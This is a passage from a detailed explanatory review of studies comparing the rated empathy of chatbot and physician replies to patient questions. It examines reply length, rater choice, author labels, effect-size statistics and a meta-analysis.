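| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 52 | 211 |
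| Average quality rating | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Average empathy rating | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Replies averaging 4 or more for empathy | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Replies averaging below 3 for empathy | 80.5% | 14.9% |

The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply in 460 of the 585 evaluations (78.6%). On the empathy scale, they rated the average physician reply slightly empathetic and the average ChatGPT reply between moderately empathetic and empathetic.

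Howcroft and colleagues convert the empathy gap to a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 1.91, more than twice the average of 0.87 across the studies they pooled. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random ChatGPT reply would score higher than a random physician's reply about 91% of the time. The SMD is this large partly because each reply's score is the average of three ratings. Ayers and colleagues give no figure for how closely the clinicians agreed, but if one clinician's reliability were 0.4, the SMD for single ratings would be about 1.5, which is still very large.

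The halo effect probably doesn't explain all of the gap in empathy. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the gap in quality was about 1.3 standard deviations, much smaller than the gap in empathy. If the clinicians had scored ChatGPT's replies higher on everything simply because they liked them, the two gaps should have been closer in size, as they were among the lay raters in the study by Ruben and colleagues. Quality and empathy ratings were still correlated, at 0.59 across the physicians' replies and 0.32 across ChatGPT's.

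The main uncertainty is about the raters. Ayers and colleagues put the preference for ChatGPT between 75.0% and 81.8% with 95% confidence, roughly the range that 585 independent judgements would give. But only five people made those judgements, averaging 117 each. The interval reflects chance in which questions the researchers drew but very little of the chance in which clinicians they used, and another five might have had different preferences.

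### One question about bleach

In one of the six exchanges that Ayers and colleagues print, someone who has splashed bleach in an eye asks about the risk of going blind. The eye is irritated and dry.

The physician answers in about 30 words, beginning "Sounds like you will be fine." The physician then says to flush the eye whenever a chemical gets in and gives the telephone number for Poison Control.

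ChatGPT's reply is about 215 words long. It opens with "I'm sorry to hear that you got bleach splashed in your eye." It then explains how to rinse the eye (from the inner corner to the outer, for at least 15 minutes), which symptoms need urgent attention, and how to soothe an eye that is merely dry. It answers the question in the last sentence, which says that blindness is unlikely.

All three clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply. On average, they rated its quality 4.00 and the physician's 3.33, and its empathy 4.67 and the physician's 2.33. Since each score was a whole number, two clinicians must have given ChatGPT a 5 for empathy and the other a 4.

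It is hard to tell what the evaluators were rewarding. One sentence in ChatGPT's reply expresses sympathy, and nearly all the rest is instruction, while the physician immediately addressed the fear of blindness. But the rating question also asked about bedside manner, and a clinician could reasonably count a patient, thorough explanation as part of that.

The exchange about a head injury suggests the same conclusion. Someone has run into a metal bar and asks whether to see a doctor. ChatGPT advises caution and explains concussion at length without expressing sympathy, yet its reply again scored 4.67 for empathy. The physician's list of warning signs scored 2.33, although the clinicians rated it slightly higher than ChatGPT's reply for quality.

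A long reply could still score poorly. When a person described pain, swelling and a little blood near the tailbone, ChatGPT wrote a long reply that began by saying the symptoms were not normal and later listed anal cancer as a possible cause. That reply scored 2.00 for empathy. The physician's reply, two short sentences suggesting an infected cyst and a visit to a doctor, scored 1.33.

In the exchange about a lingering cough, two of the three clinicians preferred the physician's reply even though ChatGPT's reply had higher average scores for both quality and empathy. So even within the same study, overall preference can't replace the empathy score.

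### How 1.5 points became "9.8 times"

The two empathy averages differ by 1.5 points on a scale that spans four points. The table below describes the same ratings in several other ways. The counts follow from the published percentages, and the third, fourth and sixth rows are not in the paper.

| Description | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 3.65 − 2.15 | 1.5 points |
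| Replies averaging 4 or more | 88 against 9 | ChatGPT had 9.8 times as many |
| Replies averaging 3 or more | 166 against 38 | ChatGPT had 4.4 times as many |
| Replies averaging below 4 | 107 against 186 | Physicians had 1.7 times as many |
| Percentage difference, scale from 1 to 5 | 1.5 / 3.65 | Physicians 41% lower |
| Percentage difference, scale from 0 to 4 | 1.5 / 2.65 | Physicians 57% lower |

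The ratio of 9.8 compares the shares of ChatGPT's and physicians' replies that scored at least 4, and it is so large because very few of the physicians' replies scored that high. With a threshold of 3, the ratio falls by more than half, but the difference in percentage points grows. At that threshold, the shares are 85% for ChatGPT and 19% for the physicians, a difference of 66 points, compared with 41 points at a threshold of 4.

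The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is small. If five more of the 195 physician responses had scored at least 4, it would have dropped from 9.8 to 6.3. The 95% confidence interval for the physicians' share runs from 2.1% to 7.7%, which corresponds to ratios from about 21 down to 6 if ChatGPT's share is held at 45.1%.

The arithmetic is correct, and Ayers and colleagues correctly describe the figure as a ratio of prevalences. Its meaning changes when people repeat it. TechTarget wrote that chatbots were "almost 10 times more empathetic" than clinicians, as if the figure measured the amount of empathy in a reply. Three years later, the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) still highlights "a nearly 10-fold difference", though it gives the two percentages.

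Ayers and colleagues reported that physicians were "41% less empathetic", a figure they got by dividing the gap of 1.5 by ChatGPT's average of 3.65. Percentages like this make sense for weight or income, where zero means none, but on this scale a reply with no empathy gets a 1. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the averages would have been 1.15 and 2.65, and the same ratings would have made physicians 57% less empathetic. Dividing by the physicians' average instead makes ChatGPT 70% more empathetic on the 1-to-5 scale and 130% more on the 0-to-4 scale. Nothing in the data favours any of these four percentages over the others, so none of them is worth quoting.

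An error in the paper makes the physicians look even worse than their scores do. It describes scores below 3 as "less than slightly empathetic", but 3 meant "moderately empathetic". Four in five physician replies actually averaged less than moderately empathetic.

### Whether the gap is only length

The most common objection to the study is that the clinicians may have rated replies higher for being longer. Mirella Lapata, who studies language processing at the University of Edinburgh, raised it when the study came out, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*. She said that without a control for length, nobody could know whether the raters had judged style, such as "verbose and flowery discourse", or content. By July 2026, Quartz was stating as fact that the chatbot's advantage came from the length of its replies, though the evidence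 doesn't establish this.

To examine the effect of length, Ayers and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the longer physician replies. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT 71.4% of the time when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and 62.0% of the time (confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%) when it was in the longest quarter. Longer physician replies also scored higher for empathy, but still significantly below ChatGPT's.

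That test is less fair than it sounds. Half of the physicians' replies were between 17 and 62 words, so the longest quarter starts at about 62. Half of ChatGPT's were between 168 and 245. A 70-word reply would fall in the physicians' longest quarter but be only a third as long as ChatGPT's average reply.

The published figures limit how high the average for the longest quarter of physician responses could be. The overall average is 52 words, so the averages of the four quarters must add up to about 208. The two middle quarters start at 17 words, so each averages at least that. Even if the shortest quarter had no words at all, the longest could average at most 208 − 17 − 17 = 174 words. That is still below ChatGPT's average of 211, so the comparison did not match responses for length. With more plausible averages of 10, 27 and 48 words for the other three quarters, the longest would average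 123.

The preference for ChatGPT weakened as physician replies got longer. Assuming the groups were of equal size, the subset results imply that the clinicians preferred ChatGPT about 86% of the time over the shorter half of physician replies, 81% over the next quarter and 62% over the longest quarter. Most of the drop occurs among replies longer than about 62 words. James Davenport of the University of Bath, commenting for the Science Media Centre, concluded that it was "not clear that an equivalent length comparison would favour ChatGPT", which is a fair reading of the trend.

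But the trend doesn't isolate the effect of length either. Physicians who write more may also care more, have more time, or be answering someone who is visibly frightened, so a physician who added 100 words of padding would not necessarily see the same gain.

Whether length distorts the comparison depends on the claim being tested. Acknowledging a worry and explaining what happens next takes words, so a careful 200-word reply gives a patient something that a 20-word reply does not. For someone choosing between the two replies as written, length is a fair thing to consider. It becomes a problem when the claim is about skill, for instance that ChatGPT is better than a physician at choosing what to say to a worried person, because testing that claim requires giving both the same amount of space.

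#### Chatbots with a word limit

Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, came closer to matching the length of chatbot and physician replies. They took 200 cancer questions that verified physicians had answered on the same forum and gave them to GPT-3.5, its successor GPT-4, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They told the chatbots to keep to 125 words, the physicians' average. Six specialists in cancer care rated the replies from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on emotional empathy, cognitive empathy and empathy overall.

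All three chatbots scored higher than the physicians on all three empathy scores. On overall empathy, the physicians averaged 2.43, GPT-3.5 3.17, GPT-4 3.28 and Claude 3.62. The chatbots led by about the same margin on emotional and cognitive empathy, so their advantage was not limited to expressions of feeling.

David Chen told MDedge, a medical news site, that with the limit in place "verbosity was no longer a significant factor". This is wrong for Claude, as the paper itself acknowledges. Claude's responses routinely exceeded the limit by 60 to 70 words and averaged 198 words. They were the longest and scored highest for empathy, so these data can't show whether Claude wrote better than GPT-4 or just wrote more.

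GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly followed the length instruction. Their responses averaged 136 and 140 words, not significantly different from the physicians' 125, but their empathy scores were still 0.74 and 0.85 points higher than the physicians'. This is the best evidence that ChatGPT's lead does not depend entirely on length.

The replies were still matched in length only on average, not pair by pair. GPT-4 wrote close to 140 words nearly every time, while the physicians' replies varied in length more than ten times as much, judging by the confidence intervals. If a few long replies pulled up the physicians' average, as probably happened in the sample from Ayers and colleagues, then for most questions the physician's reply was well under 125 words and GPT-4's was about 140.

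Chen and colleagues also found that longer replies got higher empathy scores for physicians and Claude, but not for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. This is only weak evidence that length doesn't matter for the two GPT models, because each model's replies were nearly all the same length, leaving little variation to compare with the ratings.

Both studies tested GPT-3.5. It outscored physicians by 1.50 points (about 1.9 standard deviations) with no word limit and by 0.74 points (about 1.15 standard deviations) with one. The difference between these leads might be due to response length, the subject of the questions, the wording of the scale, the raters, or the physicians, who wrote more than twice as much in the cancer sample.

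#### Brief replies about breast reconstruction

The third study seems at first to point the other way. *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions* (Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues, 2024) used ten questions from a medical practice's electronic messages. Plastic surgeons and advanced practice providers (clinicians such as nurse practitioners) answered them, and so did two versions of ChatGPT, once normally and once with a request to be brief. Medical students rated the empathy of the replies from 1 to 5. The chatbot replies averaged 2.9 overall and the clinicians' 2.0, a significant difference.

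Howcroft and colleagues list no significant difference between ChatGPT's brief replies and the clinicians' replies (p = 0.125). This could mean that ChatGPT loses its advantage when it has to be concise, but the sample was very small. Soroudi's team reports 80 replies in all in a conference abstract. Ten questions, two versions and two formats make 40 chatbot replies, 20 of them brief, which leaves 40 from clinicians.

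If the test compared those 20 with those 40, and the scores varied as much as the published standard deviations suggest, a p-value of 0.125 would correspond to a lead of about 0.37 points for the brief replies, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.85. That interval includes both zero and the 0.74 that Chen and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

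Even the p-value is in some doubt. The conference abstract reports that the brief replies did score significantly higher than the clinicians', 2.875 against 2.013, but it gives the same scores and standard deviations for all chatbot replies, which looks like a copying error. Neither of the team's two abstracts gives word counts, so the "brief" replies might have been as short as a surgeon's message or only shorter than ChatGPT's usual reply.

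#### The three studies side by side

| Study and model | Questions | Words, clinicians | Words, chatbot | Empathy, clinicians | Empathy, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers, GPT-3.5 | 195 | 52 | 211 | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Chen, GPT-3.5 | 200 | 125 | 136 | 2.43 | 3.17 |
| Chen, GPT-4 | 200 | 125 | 140 | 2.43 | 3.28 |
| Chen, Claude | 200 | 125 | 198 | 2.43 | 3.62 |
| Soroudi, ChatGPT, all replies | 10 | not given | not given | 2.0 | 2.9 |

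Length very likely accounts for part of the gap that Ayers and colleagues found. Their own subsets suggest this, and *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) also reports that longer responses got higher compassion ratings. Length probably doesn't account for the whole gap, given how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did under a word limit, but its share is unknown. The small study of brief replies adds little evidence either way. Howcroft and colleagues overstate the case when they cite Ayers and colleagues as a second demonstration that shortening a chatbot's replies lowers its empathy ratings, because Ayers and colleagues only selected longer physician replies and never shortened the chatbot's.

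A better test would not be expensive. Researchers could tell the model to make each reply no longer than the physician's reply to the same question, or pay physicians to write 200-word replies, and then have new raters score the pairs.

### The raters and the forum

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other weaknesses. All five evaluators were coauthors of the paper. They weren't told who had written each reply, but they knew what the study was about. Davenport thought that length and style "surely made it obvious in practice" which reply was ChatGPT's. He is probably right when one reply is a line or two of advice and the other is several tidy paragraphs. Outside raters who hadn't heard of the project would have been easy to find and would have reduced the concern.

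The researchers had not validated or piloted their measures of quality and empathy. The clinicians did not check the replies separately for accuracy. They were supposed to consider it as part of quality, but Davenport doubts that this worked. In one exchange about a swallowed toothpick, the physician says that it has probably reached the intestines, while ChatGPT says that without symptoms it is safe to assume the toothpick has passed through the digestive system. Davenport considers the physician more accurate, but all three clinicians preferred ChatGPT's reply and gave it 4.67 for quality, against 3.33 for the physician's.

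No patients took part in the rating, and the people who had asked the questions never gave their view. Ayers and colleagues note that patients may judge empathy differently from health professionals and may react badly to a reply from a machine. When members of the public rated a sample of the same exchanges in a study by Ruben and colleagues, the empathy gap between ChatGPT and the physicians was less than half as wide.

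The physicians were also volunteers without access to patients' records. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) argue that the physicians wrote in the style of a social network while ChatGPT used its standard conversational style. They suggest that the answers might have been more comparable if the researchers had told ChatGPT to write like a Reddit user.

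This is a good objection, and anyone could test it by asking ChatGPT to imitate the forum's replies. Its score would fall if it dropped its opening sympathy and longer explanations, as a decent imitation probably would. But this would only show how well ChatGPT can write like a hurried volunteer. Ayers and colleagues were interested in drafting a clinic's messages to its patients, so it would be more useful to have physicians reply to their own patients. Even then, many messages ask for an earlier appointment, a refill or the meaning of a particular test result, and the study provides little evidence about those.

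The letter also argues that a chatbot can imitate empathetic replies without feeling or understanding anything, so nobody should call it empathetic. Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023), who co-wrote the study, published a reply in the journal that November. The ratings don't resolve whether a chatbot can be empathetic, because they cover only expressed empathy. For the same reason, they don't show how much the physicians cared. A physician who typed "Sounds like you will be fine" between two appointments may have cared a great deal about the stranger with bleach in their eye, but the clinicians rating the replies had no way to give credit for it.

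## The same forum replies rated again under true and false author labels

The clinicians who scored the AskDocs replies for Ayers and colleagues did not know who had written them, but patients usually know, or think they know, who is answering them. Ruben and colleagues therefore showed some of the same replies to members of the public and told each reader, truthfully or falsely, that the author was a physician or a chatbot. Because the same words appeared under both labels, the researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of readers' beliefs about its author.

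### Two texts under two labels

Ruben and colleagues drew 65 of the 195 original questions at random. They left out the 12 exchanges in which a reply asked for more information, because such a reply implies that the conversation continued. Leaving these out makes the remaining replies easier to compare, but it also removes any physician who showed interest by asking. The 65 exchanges resembled the full set in length and in the clinicians' ratings of quality and empathy.

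Each of the 1,454 people in the analysis saw one question, one reply and one label. The table gives their average empathy ratings on the five-point scale.

| | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's text | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| Physicians' text | 2.58 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| Effect of the text | 1.07 | 0.97 | |

Ratings differed by about 1 point between the two texts under either label, and by about 0.3 points between the two labels for either text. The label effect was 0.35 for one text and 0.25 for the other, a difference well within chance. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published test statistics, are about 0.8 to 1.2 points for the text and about 0.1 to 0.5 points for the label.

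When both labels were true, ChatGPT scored 3.30 and the physicians 2.58. Readers' preference for a human author therefore reduced ChatGPT's lead by about 30%.

These four averages don't fit the 3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for the physicians that Ruben and colleagues report in their test of whether the original finding replicates. An ordinary average of 3.30 and 3.65 can't be as low as 3.25, and one of 2.33 and 2.58 can't be as high as 2.60. Ruben and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. One guess is that the replication test included people whom the main analysis left out. Even with the replication figures, the text effect would be 0.65, about twice the label effect.

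### Why the effect sizes look so large

Ruben and colleagues describe both effects as large. They measured effect size with partial eta squared, which divides the variance due to an effect by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance. It was 0.60 for the text and 0.17 for the label, both above the usual threshold of 0.14 for a large effect. A third of a point on a five-point scale doesn't sound large, but it counts as large here because of what the researchers seem to have treated as one observation.

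Partial eta squared can be calculated from the test statistic *F* and the degrees of freedom left for error:

partial eta squared = *F* / (*F* + error degrees of freedom)

For the text, this is 89.38 / (89.38 + 59) = 0.60. The error degrees of freedom would have been 1,450 if each of the 1,454 people had counted as one observation. A value of 59 fits an analysis of about 60 questions, with one average rating per question in each of the four conditions. The published standard deviations also fit this analysis. They are smaller in the conditions with more raters, as expected of averages, and one is only 0.51, which would be very low for individual people answering a five-point question.

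Averaging over several raters inflates partial eta squared, just as it inflates the SMD. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, analyzing those ratings without averaging would give a partial eta squared of about 0.15 for the text and 0.015 for the label. The text effect would still count as large, but the label effect would count as small, since the conventional thresholds for small and medium effects are 0.01 and 0.06.

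Analysing questions is a sensible way to test whether the result would hold for other questions. But readers of the phrase "large main effect" will probably imagine that a typical patient's opinion changed by more than 0.3 points.

### The people who failed the checks

About 41% of the 2,484 people recruited are not in the analysis. Removing people who weren't reading makes sense, since their ratings mostly add noise. Removing people who forgot the supposed author is more of a problem, because they had already seen a label and one label may have been easier to forget.

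The final sample contains 978 people who saw the physician label and 476 who saw the chatbot label. The researchers don't report how many people they assigned to each label, so the imbalance may have been deliberate. If they assigned equal numbers, about 79% of the physician group and 38% of the chatbot group passed the checks. In that case, many readers probably assumed that a doctor had answered, since the instructions described a forum called AskDocs where people post medical questions.

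In that case, the readers who remained under the chatbot label would be a selected group. People who dislike the idea of medical advice from a machine might be more likely to remember receiving it, and 0.3 would then overstate the label's effect on an average reader. The figure also describes the effect of a label that people noticed, so a line at the bottom of a clinic's message would have a smaller effect if many patients skipped it.

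The comparison of the two texts is safer because, within each label, similar numbers of people remained for each text. Under the physician label, 475 people remained for ChatGPT's text and 503 for the physicians' text. Under the chatbot label, the numbers were 246 and 230.

### Thirteen features of the replies

To find out what readers might be responding to, Ruben and colleagues had 11 trained undergraduates code the 130 replies. The students did not know the purpose of the study, and nobody mentioned AI during their training. Five or six of them scored each reply on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present), and their scores agreed closely. The last column below gives the mean difference between the two replies to each question, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

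| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgemental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
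| Validates emotion or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praises the patient for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |

ChatGPT's biggest advantage was in not seeming rushed, rather than in the features closest to most people's idea of empathy, such as validation and reassurance. Structure and biomedical information also separated the two authors more than validation did. Several of these features depend on length. A two-line answer will usually seem hurried and has little room for structure or for repeating what the patient wrote. The coders were also told to consider how often a feature occurred as well as how strong it was, which favours longer texts. Ruben and colleagues do not adjust for length,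 so we can't tell from their coding how much of ChatGPT's lead comes from writing more.

They next looked for groups of features that tended to occur together and tested how well these groups predicted readers' empathy ratings. The groups explained 62% of the variance in ratings of the physicians' replies but only 22% for ChatGPT's. Correcting for the small number of replies lowers these figures to about 60% and 17%.

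Replies from both the physicians and ChatGPT tended to be rated higher when they showed more of a group of relationship-oriented features that included validation, reassurance, active listening and praise. For the physicians, this group also included not seeming rushed. Physicians who acknowledged a patient's feelings therefore also tended to take their time, so the 62% may partly reflect effort or length. A second group, structure and encouragement to follow up, also predicted ratings of the physicians' replies. For ChatGPT, the second predictor combined an unhurried manner with collaborative language.

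ChatGPT's replies varied little in how rushed they seemed, but they varied more than the physicians' replies in how much they validated the patient's feelings, with a standard deviation of 0.81 against 0.45. A lack of variety among the replies therefore does not seem to explain the low 22%. Apparently, readers either based much of their judgement of ChatGPT on something that the 13 features missed, or disagreed so much with one another that little stable variance remained to explain.

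Another way to code the text is to classify each sentence by emotion. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) did this for replies to 100 questions from a website where people pay physicians for answers, comparing the physicians' replies with those from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neutral, factual content was the largest category in all 100 physician replies and in 99 of the 100 from each chatbot. The codebook's examples of neutral text include the physician's "Sounds like you will be fine" reply about bleach from the AskDocs study.

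The ranking depends on proportions, so a long factual reply can contain several compassionate sentences and still count as neutral. Replies averaged 194 words for physicians, 477 for GPT-4o and 889 for Gemini. Burns and colleagues collected no empathy ratings, but their results make it unlikely that readers of such replies respond mainly to a high density of emotional language.

### What the empathy question adds

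ChatGPT's lead was about as large on the readers' four other ratings as on empathy, so a halo effect is hard to rule out. The table compares those leads with the effects of the label. Both columns are averages calculated from the published means for the four conditions.

| Rating | Effect of ChatGPT's text | Effect of the physician label |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy or bedside manner | 1.02 | 0.30 |
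| Quality of information | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Would like a doctor to respond like this | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Trust | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| How good the reply was | 0.99 | 0.28 |

The text effect on empathy is only 0.03 points larger than the effect on general goodness, so the researchers would have reached the same conclusion about ChatGPT and the physicians if they had asked only "How good was this response?"

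In all four conditions, empathy received the lowest average of the five ratings. ChatGPT's text under the physician label, for example, scored 4.19 for quality and 3.65 for empathy. Readers evidently thought a reply could be more informative than empathetic, but they distinguished the two to a similar extent for both authors, so we can learn little from this about how the authors differ.

Ruben and colleagues used the coded features to predict only the empathy ratings, but they could also have used them to predict the ratings of information quality. If validation and active listening predicted the empathy ratings much better, this would be evidence that the empathy question measured something distinct. If they predicted both equally well, the 62% would reflect what makes readers like a reply.

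The label effects are weak evidence that the questions measure different things. Changing the supposed author affected trust the most and quality of information the least, but the two effects differed by only 0.17 points. This order is reasonable, since facts about concussion don't depend on who wrote them. An experiment with more specific questions found a clearer separation.

### Label effects on people who told their own stories

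*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) studied the people who received the replies instead of using patient proxies. Participants recorded a description of a complicated situation in their lives, such as a parent's doubts about sending a son to live with his father. Another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat then wrote a reply, instructed to make the person feel understood or to respond empathetically. The researchers kept the two kinds of reply to a similar length. They told each recipient, truthfully or not, that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat.

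The recipients rated how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, from 1 to 7. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistical analysis, reanalyzes the study's public data on 455 people. Recipients who read Bing Chat's text felt more heard than those who read a person's (5.74 versus 5.17). But those who believed a person had written to them felt more heard than those who believed Bing Chat had (5.81 versus 5.13). The label effect (0.68) and the text effect (0.57) are too close to say which is larger.

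This analysis treated each person as one observation. Partial eta squared was 0.063 for the label and 0.047 for the text, far below the 0.17 and 0.60 from Ruben and colleagues. Yet the label shifted ratings by about half a standard deviation here, more than in that study. These partial eta squared values therefore mean little unless the reader knows what the researchers averaged.

Recipients also rated, separately, how accurately the reply captured what they had said and how connected they felt to the responder. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.32 points and connection ratings by 0.93. Recipients could compare a summary with their own story whoever had written it, but to feel connected to someone they had to believe that someone was there.

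*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which over 6,000 participants rated AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) describes the procedure for one of these studies. People shared a recent emotional experience, were told that either an AI or another participant would answer, and waited 60 seconds. GPT-4 wrote all the replies. Those who thought a person had replied gave higher empathy ratings, with a standardised mean difference of 0.34.

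For a Stanford class project, Zhao repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhao excluded people who failed an attention check, had not described an emotional experience, or had received an irrelevant reply. Among the remaining 272 participants, the difference was 0.47, which is compatible with the original 0.34 given the small sample.

Zhao also asked about separate aspects of empathy. Believing that the author was human significantly raised ratings of affective empathy and of motivational empathy (the wish to help), but had a smaller, non-significant effect on cognitive empathy. This fits the pattern in Yin and colleagues' data. People seem more willing to accept that a machine has understood their situation than that it shares their feelings or cares.

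### Labels that are always true

The experiments with false labels isolate the effect of belief about who wrote a reply, but an honest service would give its users only true labels. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) used true labels or none. Across four experiments, 556 people read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and compared a reply by GPT-4 with one by a human. The compassion score averaged three items, including a reverse-scored question about whether the reply was impersonal.

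The human writers were better than the usual crowd workers. For the first two experiments, the researchers collected replies from ten people and kept those from the five a panel ranked most compassionate. For the other two, they used volunteers trained to answer crisis lines in Toronto. These volunteers normally help people by phone, so written replies to invented strangers may not have shown them at their best.

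The next table compares text by GPT-4, ChatGPT and Bing Chat with human text in the experiments that tested both. The first column of results gives the AI text's lead when both texts carried the same label or no label. The second gives its lead when both labels were true. For Yin and colleagues, the second figure is the text effect minus the label effect, which is reasonable because the two effects did not interact.

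| Study and human writers | Raters | Scale | AI lead, same label or none | AI lead, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben, physicians on AskDocs | Patient proxies | 1–5 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| Ovsyannikova, selected writers | Third parties | 1–5 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Ovsyannikova, crisis volunteers | Third parties | 1–5 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Yin, other participants | Recipients | 1–7 | 0.57 | −0.11 |

True labels lowered ratings of the AI text by 0.3 to 0.45 points on the five-point scales. The drop in the recipients' ratings was 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, still somewhat larger as a share of the range. Recipients may care more than onlookers about who is answering them, but the studies also differ in their questions, texts and exclusions, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

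Whether the AI text keeps its lead depends just as much on the human replies it is compared with. The physicians set a low standard by answering strangers in a line or two, and ChatGPT stayed well ahead of them after authorship was disclosed. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the human writers had to make the recipient feel understood in about as many words as Bing Chat used, and they did about as well as Bing Chat when the labels were true.

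Third parties credited GPT-4 with caring language even when they knew it was the author. In the fourth experiment by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, 58 people who could see all the author labels rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were. GPT-4 scored higher than the crisis volunteers on all three, with its widest lead on caring (3.24 to 2.69). The caring items asked about things such as expressing concern and offering support, and a reader can agree that a reply expresses concern without believing that its author feels any.

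### Perry, Inzlicht and what blinded ratings leave out

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked on the experiments with GPT-4 replies, had already argued in *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy* (2023) that the author matters, because empathy needs a being who can feel and who chooses to care. The choice matters because human attention is limited. As the Association for Psychological Science overview explains the idea, a friend who sits through a difficult conversation gives up time and emotional energy, and we value the empathy partly because of that sacrifice, which a chatbot doesn't make.

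The label effects support part of this argument. People value the same words less when they think a machine produced them, and the largest losses are in connection and the emotional aspects of empathy. But the experiments can't show that the author needs to have feelings. Every supposedly human reply in Rubin and colleagues' study came from GPT-4, so the extra empathy participants perceived came from a false belief. Perry could say that participants were mistaken about what they had received, though someone who cares only about their experience could answer that they still felt better supported.

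*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* raises a different objection to Perry. A parent's empathy for a child keeps its value even if the child doubts that it is genuine, so the recipient's attitude can't be what makes empathy valuable. Attitudes can also change, and people may become less bothered by an AI author. This is a good objection to any argument that relies on ratings falling after disclosure. It is weaker against the claim that there must be someone who cares, since the parent in the example does care.

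*In praise of empathic AI* takes a more practical view. In it, Inzlicht presents a 2024 paper he wrote with Paul Bloom, Daryl Cameron and Jason D'Cruz, who had disagreed with one another about the nature and limits of empathy. They accept that AI only simulates empathy and ask where the simulation might help or harm people. Human empathy is tiring and favours people close to us, while a program can respond to anyone at any hour without tiring. They argue that if its replies make people feel better, this could improve human welfare despite serious risks. Inzlicht was later the senior author of the study with crisis volunteers, which also warns that people who rely on such support may come to expect unconditional attention from others.

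On Perry's view, whether a reply is empathy depends on who wrote it, and blinded ratings hide that. Raters who don't know the author may also assume that a person wrote the reply and credit the model with that person's concern. Ruben and colleagues had no condition without a label, so their data can't show how much of this credit unlabelled replies receive. Adding a label would only partly satisfy Perry, because a paid reader who imagines being the patient still isn't receiving anyone's attention.

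For Inzlicht and his co-authors, the missing information is mostly about how a reply affects the patient later. A score given right after reading doesn't show whether the patient slept better, asked for help when they needed it, or began to avoid friends who had less patience than a chatbot. Comparing two replies also assumes that the patient could get either one. A physician had answered every question in the AskDocs sample, but someone with chest pain at three in the morning may only be able to get a reply from a chatbot.

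Perry and Inzlicht now agree on much of the evidence. Both co-wrote the review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that AI text gets higher empathy ratings, that believing a text came from AI lowers those ratings, and that people still prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* notes that most earlier experiments assigned people a source of empathy instead of letting them choose. Blinded ratings can't detect a preference for human empathy, because raters don't know which replies came from a person.

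## Fifteen comparisons with health professionals pooled

By the end of 2024, more than a dozen research teams had compared a chatbot's replies with those of doctors, nurses or therapists. Howcroft and colleagues combined their results in a meta-analysis, which converts the studies' results to a common scale and averages them. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, a chatbot received significantly higher empathy ratings than the professionals. The average advantage was a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20.

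A pooled average is most useful when its studies measured roughly the same thing. These studies used different questions about empathy, different raters and very different human writers. Their results range from a large lead for the chatbot to a large lead for the doctors.

### Which studies counted

Howcroft and colleagues searched seven databases up to 11 November 2024 and found 987 records. Eligible studies compared a large language model with human health professionals on empathy, using real patients or messages that real patients had written. The review excluded scripted chatbots and questions made up by researchers. Howcroft and colleagues kept 34 articles after reading titles and abstracts, and 15 after reading the full texts. The AskDocs study by Ayers and colleagues came out in 2023, and the other 14 came out in 2024.

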